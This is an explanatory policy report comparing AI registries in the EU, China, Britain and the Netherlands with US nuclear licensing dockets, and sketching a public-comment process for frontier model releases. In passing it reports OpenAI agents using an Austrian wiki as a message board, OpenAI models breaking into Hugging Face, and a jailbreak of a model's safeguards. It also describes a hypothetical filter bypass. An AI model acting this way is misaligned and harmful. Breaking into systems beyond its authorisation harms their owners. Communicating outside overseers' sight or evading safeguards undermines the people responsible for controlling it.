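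Providers of systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control register in a secure section of the database. According to a compliance guide from Standard Intelligence, only the Commission and certain national authorities can open this section. Its entries omit the description of the system's data and logic, the declaration of compliance and the instructions for use, all of which appear in public entries on systems such as hiring tools.

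Some of this secrecy seems reasonable, since a description of how a system spots false documents might help people forge better ones. There seems to be less reason to hide a system's existence, its general purpose, and the countries where it is available. Articles 49 and 71 don't even require the Commission to publish the number of restricted entries.

Providers of AI for critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supply, register with national authorities rather than in the EU database. Companies that test a high-risk system in real-world conditions before selling it file an entry in the database, but the public can read it only if the company agrees.

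### Products that providers judge not to be high-risk

A product with one of the listed uses can still be exempt from the high-risk rules if its provider concludes that it poses no significant risk. The Act allows this in four situations, for example when the software performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares material for someone else's assessment. Software that profiles people is never exempt. Providers have an incentive to conclude that their products are exempt, because high-risk products need far more paperwork. The Act therefore requires them to register exempt products too.

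The Commission originally proposed to drop that requirement, according to the law firm CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*. Parliament and the member states kept it. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, describes these entries as crucial for market surveillance and public accountability, but it deletes two fields from the form: the list of EU countries where the product is available, and a short summary of why the provider considers it not high-risk.

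The loss of the summary matters more because, under the Omnibus, the public will still see which of the four exceptions a provider relied on, but not why the provider thinks it applies. The provider must still write down its assessment before it sells the product, but only national authorities can ask to see it. Dropping the summary saves providers very little work, since they could have taken it from that assessment.

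### Whether the database is running

The Omnibus also postponed most of the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. Only one had appeared by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers keep up to date. The rules will apply to the uses in Annex III from December 2, 2027, and to AI in regulated products from August 2, 2028.

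The new dates cover the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. Article 49 is in the fifth section, so the duty to register has formally applied since August 2, 2026. But the first section, which defines high-risk systems, does not yet apply, so a provider could reasonably argue that it has nothing to register until December 2027.

The European Commission's *High-Risk AI Systems Database* has a website labelled "POC", presumably for "proof of concept", with a page of welcoming text but no visible entries. The Commission does not seem to have announced a launch, and the database does not appear to be in real use as of early December 2026.

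Even when finished, the database would not provide the "comprehensive view of AI systems deployed across the EU" described on its welcome page. When the European Commission drafted the Act, it estimated that 85 percent of AI systems would face no requirements at all, according to its answers to companies' questions.

Some high-risk products may never appear in the EU database. If a product is already on sale when the rules start to apply, its provider has to comply only after a significant change to its design, unless the product is for public authorities, in which case the deadline is August 2, 2030. A company that starts selling a hiring tool to private employers in November 2027 could keep selling it for years without registering it. But software built on a frontier model tends to change often, and regulators will have to decide whether switching to a newer model counts as a significant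 change.

### Where frontier models are recorded

The Act distinguishes a frontier model from an AI system, which combines a model with other components, such as a user interface. The database classifies systems by purpose, so it has no obvious place for a model that can write poems, sort job applications and find flaws in software.

Developers notify the Commission, under Article 52 of the EU AI Act, of any model that will pass the EU's compute threshold. The public cannot read these notices, but it will have access to a list of models. *Article 52*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the provision, states that the Commission must publish a list of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" and keep it up to date, while protecting confidential business information. The list should normally include models above the compute threshold. The provision sets no deadline and does not specify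 what details the list must give about each model.

The Commission had apparently not published the list by early December 2026, 16 months after the rules on general-purpose models began to apply. It probably has most of the information it needs. In August 2026 the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent developers its first formal requests for information. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, those with systemic-risk models received additional questions. The office must therefore have had at least a working idea of which developers had such models.

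The Chinese legal commentary *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (Huxiu, 2026) points out that the Commission did not publish the names of the more than 30 companies that received the requests. In September the Commission also declined to tell reporters which versions of the models were available in the EU (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*), which is one of the most basic facts a registry could contain.

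Developers also send reports of serious incidents to the AI Office. In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed one about its agents' use of an Austrian wiki as a message board, but would not say when it received the report. Cornelißen points out that the date matters because the Act requires developers to report such incidents without undue delay.

Once published, the list may not show exactly which models are on the market, because the European Commission treats a developer's later versions of a model as the same model. One entry could therefore cover several products that the public thinks of as separate. The Commission accepts that telling whether a release is really a new model may require unpublished technical details.

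Unreleased models could be missing as well. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Huxiu argues that this makes it unclear whether the Act's safety duties covered the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face. But the Commission considers a model used internally to be on the market if the developer needs it to provide a service to customers in the EU, or if it affects the rights of people there.

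The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking these rules or for giving incomplete or misleading answers. Article 52 gives the public no comparable remedy if the Commission fails to publish the list.

### What developers have to publish themselves

The AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of the content they used to train each general-purpose model. The Commission began enforcing this requirement in August 2026 (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026). Its template asks for the main datasets and, for material collected from the web, the internet domains that supplied the most. McKernon and colleagues left data sources out of their proposed registry, so the EU gives the public more information about them than the registry would have given officials. Developers of models already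 on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The AI Office receives the rest of a model's technical documentation on request. Companies that build products on the model receive some information about its abilities and limits.

Most of the big developers have signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from 2025 that sets out one way to comply with the Act. A signatory that has a model with systemic risk writes a safety framework and a report on the model, and sends both to the AI Office. It has to publish summaries of them only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary of a model report describes the risk assessment results and the safeguards in general terms. The company may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would make the safeguards less effective.

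The company initially decides whether a summary is necessary, so the public may not get one. California's SB 53 is firmer because it requires large developers to publish their frameworks, which they may redact, and summaries of their risk assessments. But the AI Office routinely receives the full reports from signatories, while in California the company keeps the unredacted text.

### A hiring tool built on a frontier model

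Suppose it is 2028 and a fictional Belgian company, Cedar, has just started selling Shortlist, a tool that ranks job applicants. Shortlist runs on Alder's frontier model, Heron. A bank in Madrid and the city of Ghent both use Shortlist. The bank turns down an applicant, who wants to know how it assessed her.

| Record | Who can read it | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar's entry in the EU database | Anyone | Cedar's details; Shortlist's purpose, basic workings, countries of sale and instructions |
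| Ghent's entry in the EU database | Anyone | Ghent's use of Shortlist; a summary of its rights assessment |
| Alder's notice under Article 52 | The Commission | Heron's training compute and how Alder estimated it |
| List of models with systemic risk | Anyone, once the Commission publishes it | Heron, perhaps under a name that covers several versions |
| Summary of Heron's training content | Anyone | Main datasets and web domains |
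| Alder's full report on Heron, if Alder has signed the Code | The AI Office | Detailed risk assessment and safeguards |
| Alder's summary of that report | Anyone, if publication is necessary | General results and safeguards |

An applicant to the bank could learn a fair amount about Shortlist from the database if she knew its name. The database has no entry for the bank, though the bank has a separate duty to tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system. An applicant to the city of Ghent could look up both the tool and the city's assessment of it.

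She might never find out that Shortlist runs on Heron, because the database has no field for the underlying model. Cedar could name Heron in its description of how the product works, or just write "a large language model". The AI Office supervises Heron, while a national authority normally supervises Shortlist. If Alder made the hiring tool itself, the Omnibus would generally put both under the AI Office. In either case, if researchers later discovered that Heron marks down people with gaps in their careers, officials could not rely on the database to find every hiring tool built on it. The Commission could solve this with one extra field, if legislators added it to Annex VIII. Some companies would object to naming their supplier, though many already advertise it.

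Cedar might also sell a simpler product that converts job applications into a standard layout. It could register the product as not high-risk on the ground that it performs a narrow procedural task. If the product also dropped some details from the applications, the entry might not reveal this, and readers would no longer have the summary of Cedar's reasons to help them notice.

### China's filings

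China began requiring companies to file their algorithms with the government before most countries had any AI register. The system began with rules announced in 2021 for recommendation algorithms, which choose the videos or posts people see, according to a review by the AI policy research group Convergence Analysis (2024). If an algorithm could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider had ten days to file its name, the field of use and a self-assessment. Later rules extended the duty to software that generates images, audio and video, and then to generative AI services such as chatbots.

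The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, publishes part of what it collects. It had listed 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024 and 346 by the end of March 2025. The list gives little more than the name of the service, the company, the place and the date. Public filings for algorithms also briefly describe how the algorithm works and what it is for. Matt Sheehan and Sharon Du's *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (2022) explains that companies' full filings to the regulator cover training data and include a security self-assessment, which the regulator does not publish.

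The list of generative AI services is probably a fairly good guide to which Chinese chatbots the public can lawfully use, because officials can keep a service off the market until it completes the process. This power led the James Madison Institute to call the Chinese system licensing. A register without such power behind it would probably have more gaps. The Chinese list covers services offered to the public, so it provides little information about models that companies use only internally.

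### The British and Dutch registers

Britain and the Netherlands have public registers of the algorithms that government bodies use. British records follow the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a form that dates from 2021. Each record begins with a short summary for general readers, then covers who is responsible for the tool, what data it uses, how staff review its output, and what the risks are. These records give more detail than the Chinese list, and often more than entries in the EU database will.

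Getting departments to write the records has been difficult. The British government made them compulsory for central departments in February 2024, through policy rather than law. In November 2024 the Guardian reported that no department had registered an AI system since then. The government published a batch of records soon afterwards, but Parliament's Public Accounts Committee still counted only 33 in January 2025.

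A survey by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, gives some idea of how many records were missing. In autumn 2023, 37 percent of the 87 public bodies that answered, or about 32, were using AI. More than a year later, the register had roughly one record for each of those bodies. The comparison is rough because the standard covers only tools that deal directly with the public or significantly influence decisions about them, and some of those tools don't use AI. Even so, the typical body probably had more than one such tool.

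The Dutch government opened its algorithm register in December 2022 and left organisations largely free to decide whether to take part. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit published a survey of 70 central government organisations. They reported 433 AI systems, including experiments, of which only about 5 percent (some 22 systems) were in the register. Some of the missing systems were presumably small pilots that few citizens would encounter. But the register already had several hundred entries for algorithms of all kinds, and a visitor could not have told how much was missing. Finding that out required auditors with the standing to question every organisation directly.

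Missing entries might be less of a problem for frontier models, because a few dozen models from well-known companies are much easier to count, at least after release, than thousands of tools scattered across a government. Entries with too little detail could be a bigger problem, because AI companies have commercial secrets to protect and lawyers to help them disclose only what the form requires.

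There is less evidence on who reads these registers. In Britain the Public Law Project, a legal charity, compiled its own register of automated tools in government, partly through freedom of information requests. This suggests that lawyers and campaigners wanted more information than the official register gave them. Sheehan and Du used the Chinese filings to work out what officials there wanted to know about algorithms. In *Dutch Comfort*, a commentary on the early city registers in Amsterdam and Helsinki, Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen (2021) warned that such registers can encourage "ethics theater", making harmful uses of AI in welfare systems look normal.

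The known readers of these registers are mostly researchers, lawyers, campaigners and journalists. There seems to be little evidence that ordinary people look up the systems that make decisions about them, perhaps because they would first need to know which system to look for. That may not matter much if specialists read the entries on their behalf, but it makes downloadable data and consistent model names more valuable than a welcoming home page.

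## How a nuclear licensing docket works

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps a public file on every reactor that a company applies to build. The file contains far more than an entry in any AI register, because the NRC has to examine the reactor and give its reasons before construction can start. Anyone can read most of the file during the review. People who live nearby can also demand a hearing if they can support a specific objection.

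The docket for Kemmerer Unit 1, a sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming, is a recent example. The applicant was a subsidiary of TerraPower, which Bill Gates co-founded.

### From application to permit

TerraPower did years of preliminary work with the NRC before applying for a construction permit in March 2024, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves TerraPower construction permit*. A company and its regulator can therefore settle much before a docket opens, though the NRC posts many of the documents from this stage.

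The NRC's staff first check that an application is complete enough to review. If it is, they accept it and give it a docket number, which for Kemmerer was 50-613. They accepted the Kemmerer application on May 14, 2024, and expected to finish their safety evaluation 27 months later, in August 2026, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *The NRC Issues Construction Permit for Terrapower’s Natrium Reactor*.

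The NRC then publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, explaining how to find the application and how to request a hearing. The NRC's *Application for License*, a notice for a laser enrichment plant, gives the application's number in ADAMS, the NRC's online document system. Anyone can search ADAMS, and every document in it has its own number, so critics, journalists and judges can all cite the same version of a document.

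Staff do much of the safety review in writing. If they doubt a figure, such as how hot a pipe could get in an accident, they send the company a formal question. The question and answer normally go into ADAMS, so a reader can follow the argument and see whether the company changed its design.

Staff also audit the company's internal calculations, often by reading them on a website the company controls. Those calculations usually stay out of the docket. Staff write a summary of the audit, and the company has to file any information the staff need for their findings. The docket is therefore a good record of the reasons for a decision, but it doesn't contain everything the staff saw.

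The review ends with a safety evaluation, in which staff explain, topic by topic, why the application meets the regulations or what conditions it needs. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of experts independent of the staff, has traditionally also reviewed each new reactor and published its advice. Staff finished Kemmerer's safety evaluation on December 1, 2025, about eight months ahead of the original schedule.

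An environmental review takes place at the same time. For Kemmerer, staff published a draft environmental impact statement, accepted comments from anyone, and responded to them in the final version in October 2025. Commenting was the easiest way for the public to take part, since it did not require a lawyer or a home near the site. Staff had to consider the comments but did not have to agree with them.

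The commissioners authorised the permit on March 4, 2026. Staff issued it on March 9, almost 22 months after accepting the application, and announced it with a record of decision in the NRC's *US SFR Owner, LLC; Kemmerer Power Station, Unit 1; Construction Permit* (2026). Construction officially began on April 23, according to POWER Magazine's *TerraPower’s Kemmerer 1 Enters Construction*. TerraPower still needs an operating licence to run the reactor. That application will require another review, and there will be another chance to request a hearing.

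### How to get an objection admitted

No outside objection to Kemmerer seems to have reached a hearing. To get a hearing, a person must file a petition by a deadline, which for years was normally 60 days after the notice. The petition must meet the requirements in section 2.309 of the NRC's regulations (eCFR, *Rules of General Applicability*).

One requirement is standing, which means the licence could harm the petitioner's own interests. The NRC generally presumes standing for anyone who lives within about 50 miles of a proposed power reactor, and a group can have standing through a member who lives there. A researcher in Boston who finds a mistake in the Kemmerer application can write to the NRC about it, but can't get a hearing on that basis alone.

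The petitioner also needs at least one admissible "contention", a specific claim that something in the application is wrong or missing. Each contention must:

- state the issue of law or fact and briefly explain its basis
- fall within the scope of the proceeding and matter to a finding that the NRC has to make
- give supporting facts or expert opinions, with sources
- show a genuine dispute with the applicant, citing the relevant passages or identifying what they leave out.

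Suppose a neighbour of a planned reactor writes that sodium is dangerous because it burns in air. This is true, but a licensing board would reject the contention because it does not identify a mistake in the application. She would have a much better chance if she cited the page on sodium fires, pointed out that the company assumes its detectors would find a leak within ten minutes, and attached an engineer's statement that similar detectors have taken an hour. To write that contention, she would need access to the application, an engineer, probably a lawyer, and the money to pay them.

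The rules used to be looser. Hearings grew longer in the years after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, according to an internal NRC history. The NRC later began to require supporting facts or expert opinion and a genuine dispute, to prevent what it regarded as abuse of the process.

For a long time the NRC could also admit people without standing if they seemed likely to contribute something useful, but it rarely did. The NRC's *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), a proposed rule from March, found only two cases since 2004 in which a board had used this power. In one the petitioner had standing anyway, and in the other the commissioners overturned the board's decision. The proposed rule would abolish the power.

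### The licensing board and the courts

A successful petitioner becomes a party to the case, called an intervenor. The case normally goes to a licensing board of three judges who are independent of the staff reviewing the application. Typically, one judge is a lawyer and the other two are technical experts. The parties exchange relevant documents and file written testimony from their experts. The board then weighs the evidence and decides whether the objection is right.

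Until 2004 these hearings were often more like trials. The NRC's *Changes to Adjudicatory Process* (2004) made most of them less formal. Judges now ask most of the questions, and lawyers do little cross-examination. Citizens' groups sued, arguing that the Atomic Energy Act required formal hearings and that the agency had held this view for 45 years, but they lost in a federal appeals court.

A board can reject an objection, require more analysis, add a condition to a licence or refuse the licence. The losing side can ask the commissioners to review the decision and can then go to a federal appeals court. The court decides whether the NRC followed the law and gave adequate reasons, but doesn't decide for itself whether the reactor is safe. In July 2026, for example, an appeals court upheld the NRC's use of one general study of severe accidents when it renews plants' licences (Patel, 2026,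 *Federal Court Upholds NRC’s Generic Severe-Accident Review for Nuclear Plant License Renewals*).

The Atomic Energy Act also requires a hearing on certain licences, including construction permits for power reactors, even if nobody objects. The commissioners historically held this mandatory hearing near the end of a review to check the staff's work, according to *NRC Introduces Major Overhaul of Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis. The hearing gave the public another account of the staff's reasoning, but it did not give outsiders the rights of a party.

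### What the NRC withholds

Section 2.390 of the NRC's regulations lets a company ask the agency to withhold trade secrets and other confidential commercial information. The company has to mark the passages and file a sworn statement explaining its reasons. The NRC considers whether the company normally keeps the information confidential, whether it is already public, and whether its release would probably cause substantial competitive harm. If the information passes this test, the NRC can still weigh the company's interest in confidentiality against the public's need to understand the basis for a decision.

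This requirement is stricter than the Supreme Court's *Argus Leader* test for FOIA requests, which does not require substantial competitive harm. Companies normally also file a public copy of the document with the confidential passages removed. Readers can see where text is missing and can often tell what it was about.

Security information gets stronger protection. A plan that shows where guards stand, or which equipment an attacker would need to destroy, stays out of the public file. Only people who need the information and have passed a background check can read it.

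A party to a case can sometimes read documents that the public can't. Suppose an intervenor's engineer needs a confidential calculation to test the claim about sodium leaks. The board can issue a protective order that lets the engineer read the calculation and use it in the case, but not publish or share it. Someone who is still preparing a petition can also request access, under procedures the NRC adopted in 2008. Petitioners normally had to apply within ten days of the hearing notice, show that they were likely to have standing, and explain why they needed the information.

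Protective orders let an outside expert test evidence that the agency can't publish. The AI registry proposals generally lack this option. But the public has to rely on the expert and the board, and may see only a redacted version of their arguments.

### What objectors have achieved

The NRC expects about 15 proceedings a year to attract hearing requests. According to the investment newsletter *The NRC Put a Clock on Reactor Hearings* (Gayed, 2026), the agency estimates that boards will grant requests in about 60 percent of these proceedings and that only about a third will reach an evidentiary hearing.

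Objectors may have achieved something in the other cases too, which a count of victories at hearings would miss. If a contention argues that an application lacks an analysis, the company can supply the analysis, and that usually ends the dispute. The intervenor has not won a ruling, but the NRC and the public have a better application to read.

Intervenors have occasionally forced changes to safety requirements. In the early 1970s, critics in several licensing cases argued that reactors' emergency cooling systems might not work. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, held long national hearings in 1972 and 1973. The final rule lowered the maximum temperature allowed for the metal around the fuel during an accident from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit at reactors across the country.

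In another example, a licensing board refused the Byron plant in Illinois an operating licence in January 1984, after local groups challenged the quality of its construction. The owner had to produce more evidence from reinspections, and the board authorised the licence that October. The hearing showed that the evidence for sound construction had been weak, though nobody can know whether Byron would otherwise have had an accident.

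More recently, environmental groups successfully argued that the NRC could not base its environmental review on an old general study when it extended the licences of the Turkey Point plant in Florida for a second time. The commissioners rejected the argument in 2020 but accepted it in 2022, after their membership had changed. The NRC then had to update the study, which affected other plants that wanted a second extension.

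These cases show that an objector can find a problem that the regulator missed or dismissed. But they are spread over half a century, and the two safety examples are old, so they don't show that hearings routinely make reactors safer.

### Whether the hearings are worth their cost

Orrick's *NRC Proposes to Streamline Contested Hearings in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), a law firm's analysis, criticizes drawn-out hearings on issues with little effect on public health, safety or the environment. The NRC has also complained that representatives without legal training misunderstand the procedure and make arguments that a board cannot consider.

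The direct costs are fairly modest for the industry. Gayed reports an NRC estimate that applicants, petitioners and the agency together spent $59.9 million a year on contested cases under the old rules, or about $4 million for each of 15 proceedings. An applicant spent an average of 3,925 hours on a proceeding, roughly two people's work for a year. An intervenor's costs may be lower, but they can be much harder for a local group to pay.

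Delay probably costs more for a company that has already bought equipment or promised electricity to customers. The NRC's old model schedule allowed about nine months for the evidentiary stage, but that stage took substantially longer on average. It generally began only after the staff had finished their review, so it could add most of a year to the process.

Not every hearing delays a project. The NRC can approve many changes to an existing licence while a hearing continues, if it finds they pose no significant hazard. A board's decision also normally takes effect during an appeal. The risk of delay is greatest for a new reactor, because the law may require the hearing to finish before the NRC can issue the licence.

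Defenders of the process argue that the file makes both sides more careful. A company's engineers know that a hostile expert may check their figures, and staff know that approving a weak analysis leaves a record of their reasons that a judge may read. In a 1974 case about the River Bend plant in Louisiana, the Atomic Energy Commission's appeal board rejected the claim that intervenors contributed nothing, writing that public participation had frequently helped in cases it had reviewed.

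This effect is hard to measure, because much of it would consist of mistakes that companies never made. But some groups that want faster licensing also see value in the process. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *NIA Public Comments* supports keeping the public's opportunity to raise concerns while strictly applying the tests for objections. Lawyers at Pillsbury (2026), commenting on the March proposal, asked the NRC to simplify rather than abolish the hearing file that staff prepare for the parties.

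The cost figures are mainly an argument against long hearings, and a much weaker one against publishing the documents. At Kemmerer, the staff finished its review early with a public docket open throughout, so a public docket can be compatible with a quick review.

### What has changed since 2024

Congress and the president have both told the NRC to work faster. The ADVANCE Act, which became law in July 2024, sets deadlines for licensing certain reactors that use an approved design at or next to an existing nuclear site. From the date of docketing, the NRC has 18 months to finish its safety and environmental reviews, 24 months to finish any hearings, and 25 months to make a final decision.

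President Trump's Executive Order 14300, signed in May 2025, directs the NRC to decide on any new reactor within 18 months and on the continued operation of an existing one within a year. It also requires the NRC to streamline public hearings and to consider the economic and national security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety.

The NRC began with smaller changes. In November 2025 it repealed several hearing rules without asking for public comment, saying they were duplicates or conflicted with statutes (NRC, 2025). It issued its main proposal in March 2026 and gave the public a month to comment.

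The final rule took effect on December 3, 2026, and applies to hearing opportunities that the NRC announces from that date. It divides cases into three tracks:

| Track | Typical case | Time to request a hearing | Target for finishing, counted from the notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | A new reactor without an already approved design | 60 days | 262 days |
| Focused | Most licence renewals and amendments | 45 days | 217 days |
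| Expedited | Certain small increases in a reactor's power | 30 days | 147 to 162 days |

Hearings now begin as soon as practicable after a board admits a contention, even if staff have not finished their review, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026), which carries the NRC's announcement. On the standard track, the board then has 135 days to decide and can extend the deadline only in extraordinary circumstances.

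The order of events may matter more to intervenors than the number of days, because they could have to argue a case before the staff publish their full analysis, which is often the most useful document in the docket. If the NRC had applied these targets to Kemmerer and published a hearing notice on the day it accepted the application, the target date would have been January 31, 2025, ten months before staff finished the safety evaluation. This could happen even though the hearing can wait if the staff aren't ready to take a position, and intervenors can raise new objections when important information appears.

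The NRC kept its existing standard for standing and did not make contentions harder to admit. It also dropped a plan to make petitioners submit more of their evidence at the start. In March it had proposed requiring groups to appear through a lawyer, but Gayed reports that the final rule preserves non-lawyers' ability to represent themselves. This probably means an officer of a local group can still speak for it.

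Parties will nevertheless receive fewer documents. Staff no longer have to compile a hearing file, and the parties generally don't have to disclose internal text and voice messages. Readers can still search ADAMS, but they have to find the relevant documents without a ready-made file, and on most tracks they have less time to do it. Boards also no longer have to hold oral hearings by default.

The NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026), in force since May 15, also loosened the rules for the mandatory hearing, and a policy announced in June moved the hearing towards the start of the review. ExchangeMonitor's *NRC could hold mandatory hearings sooner* (2026) reports that the NRC wants the hearing to focus on public engagement and exchanging information. The public may get to speak earlier, but the commissioners will no longer routinely use the hearing to question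 the staff's finished work.

Two changes from the autumn affect how much independent analysis reaches the docket. In October the NRC adopted a rule that makes it easier for applicants to rely on earlier approvals of demonstration reactors by the Energy Department or the War Department. If the detailed reasoning for those approvals stays in another department's files, the NRC docket may contain the conclusion without all the evidence. In November the NRC announced a rule to focus the reactor safeguards committee on new or safety-significant issues, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The docket for a reactor with a familiar design might then contain no letter from the committee.

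In July, the NRC also proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing (Patel 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*), which does not appear to have become final by early December. As of December 5, the new hearing rule had been in force for only two days, so nobody yet knows whether boards can meet its deadlines or how many objectors will be able to prepare a case in time.

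## Public comment on high-risk AI deployments

When an American agency writes a rule for a whole industry, it must normally publish a draft and consider public comments. The public can comment on a decision about a single applicant, such as the owner of one reactor, only if some other law provides for it. The FRONTIER Act would let people comment on AI rules, but hardly anyone has worked out how they could comment on the release of a particular model.

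### Comments on general rules

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets out the notice-and-comment procedure for rules, now in section 553 of title 5 of the US Code. The statute sets no minimum comment period, but agencies usually allow 30 to 60 days. An agency has to answer significant comments, which are roughly those that would give it a reason to change the rule if they were right.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would apply section 553 to every regulation issued under it. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes this rulemaking power as narrow. The bill would require three sets of rules within 180 days of enactment: the minimum contents of frontier AI frameworks, the licensing of outside assessors, and the criteria for deciding when a changed model or framework needs a new disclosure. The Under Secretary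 could also write standards for redactions. A researcher could ask for a rule requiring companies to justify each redaction separately, and the Commerce Department would have to explain a refusal.

With 60 days for comments, officials would have only 120 days to draft the rules, read the comments and answer them. They would also be starting from nothing. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the bill creates the position of Under Secretary in a single line of its definitions.

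None of this would let anyone comment on Heron, Alder's fictional model. The bill doesn't require a licence to release a model. Even if it did, section 553 wouldn't cover the licensing decision, because American law treats licensing separately from rulemaking.

### Who has proposed comments on a single release

Several people have proposed that the government approve individual models, but they say little about the public's role in the decision. The most detailed plan is probably the *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), a model bill from the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group. Under the bill, a new agency would issue separate permits for hardware, training, possession of a model's weights and deployment of what the bill calls high-concern systems.

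According to *RTFB*, Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the bill, the agency would have a randomly chosen panel of three judges review a permit application within 60 days, with help from private technical evaluators. A company that lost could go to an appeal board, which could reconsider the whole case, and then to court. Mowshowitz criticizes the appeals for protecting companies from wrongful refusals when he thinks the bigger danger is that the panel grants a permit it should have refused.

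Giving outsiders a right of appeal could be one remedy, though Mowshowitz doesn't suggest it. The bill includes a Deputy Administrator for Public Interest. Jules Robins, another reader quoted in the commentary, liked having a second official who could challenge the agency's head for being too lenient, but worried that confidentiality rules could stop the deputy from doing so. The commentary mentions no right for the public to comment on an application, but it skips the bill's rulemaking procedures. A revised version, the Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025), would base permits on private audits.

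US Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed in 2023 that an independent body license sophisticated AI models. Their later bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, is narrower. It would require developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations to join an Energy Department testing programme and hand over code, training data or weights on request. A developer that deployed a system without taking part would owe at least $1 million a day.

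The 2025 bill would let a developer that cooperated fully with testing release its system even after an alarming report. The testing would be classified, the formal report would go to the participants, and the bill has no docket or comment period. Yet the programme would look for risks to civil liberties and labour markets as well as weapons risks, and trade unions or civil rights groups might know things about those first two subjects that testers with security clearances do not. The Energy Department would also have to recommend a permanent oversight system to Congress within 360 days, including any licensing requirements, so a public docket could still be added later.

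Others want AI models to be approved the way medicines are. The psychologist Gary Marcus, for example, told a Senate committee in May 2023 that AI needed a safety review like the FDA's before widespread release. But the FDA's process is only partly open to the public. The agency generally won't confirm that it has an application for a new drug unless the company has already announced it. It publishes its reviews after approval, and the public can usually comment beforehand only when the agency consults a panel of outside advisers.

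*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes release licensing in which officials could require more tests, stronger safeguards or further training if they found a model's test results inadequate.

The New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A8195* (2023) would license high-risk AI systems. Its section on formal hearings comes right after the penalties, so the hearings are probably for companies accused of violations.

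None of these proposals seems to set out a full procedure for public comment on a specific frontier model. Supporters of deployment dockets would have to assemble one from parts of other systems.

### How a deployment docket could work

Suppose a law requires the developer Alder to get approval before releasing its model Heron. A workable docket might borrow its documents from the FRONTIER Act, its questions from the 2024 model bill and its secrecy rules from nuclear licensing.

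When Alder applies, the agency opens a docket by numbering the application and publishing a notice with a deadline for comments. The law could require a docket for the first model in a family, any release of weights, and listed uses such as assessing benefit claims. If it required one for every update, the agency would soon have more dockets than it could read.

Alder files a complete application and a public copy. Both describe Heron's intended uses and test results, much as a model report under the FRONTIER Act would. They also answer the questions that Mowshowitz lists from the model bill's section on deployment: what evidence shows that the model behaves as intended under plausible conditions, and how Alder would trace misuse, monitor the model, and shut it down. Outsiders also need access to Heron itself, because they can learn much less about a model than about a reactor from documents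 alone. Alder could give registered testers limited access during the comment period.

Anyone may submit a comment, and a smaller group may request a hearing. A commenter who reports that a certain kind of request got past a model's filter in 40 of 200 attempts, and attaches the transcripts, should probably get a hearing, while one who only says that a model is dangerous would not. Staff could repeat the filter test the same afternoon, whereas they can rarely test a claim about a reactor accident that quickly.

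The agency groups the comments by argument and answers those that could change its decision, but it does not need to answer general complaints about AI. It then approves the release, approves it with conditions or refuses it, and publishes its reasons. A 30-day comment period would fit within the model bill's 60-day review. The law should also specify what happens if the agency misses the deadline, since automatic refusal would let a slow agency block Heron indefinitely and automatic approval would let the agency skip the review.

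Alder may remove working attack methods, details of how it protects the weights, and real trade secrets from the public copy. The copy shows where each removed passage was and why Alder removed it. An outside expert could read some of the removed material under a protective order, as experts can in nuclear cases.

The law itself would have to include a duty to answer public comments. The developer has a stronger claim to be heard, because *Governing AI R&D* (2025), a study of the legal limits on AI regulation, notes that approval rules may raise questions of procedural due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure. That right would protect the developer but do little for a member of the public who thinks the model is unsafe.

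### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

Such decisions can take effect quickly, as a dispute in 2026 shows. At 5:21 pm on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter about its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic immediately needed an export licence to give any foreign person access, including its own foreign employees working in the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

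The letter gave no details of the danger, which officials had described only verbally, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic understood that they were worried about a jailbreak (a way around Fable 5's safeguards) that essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. Anthropic still supported letting the government block unsafe deployments, provided that a statute set out a transparent and fair process.

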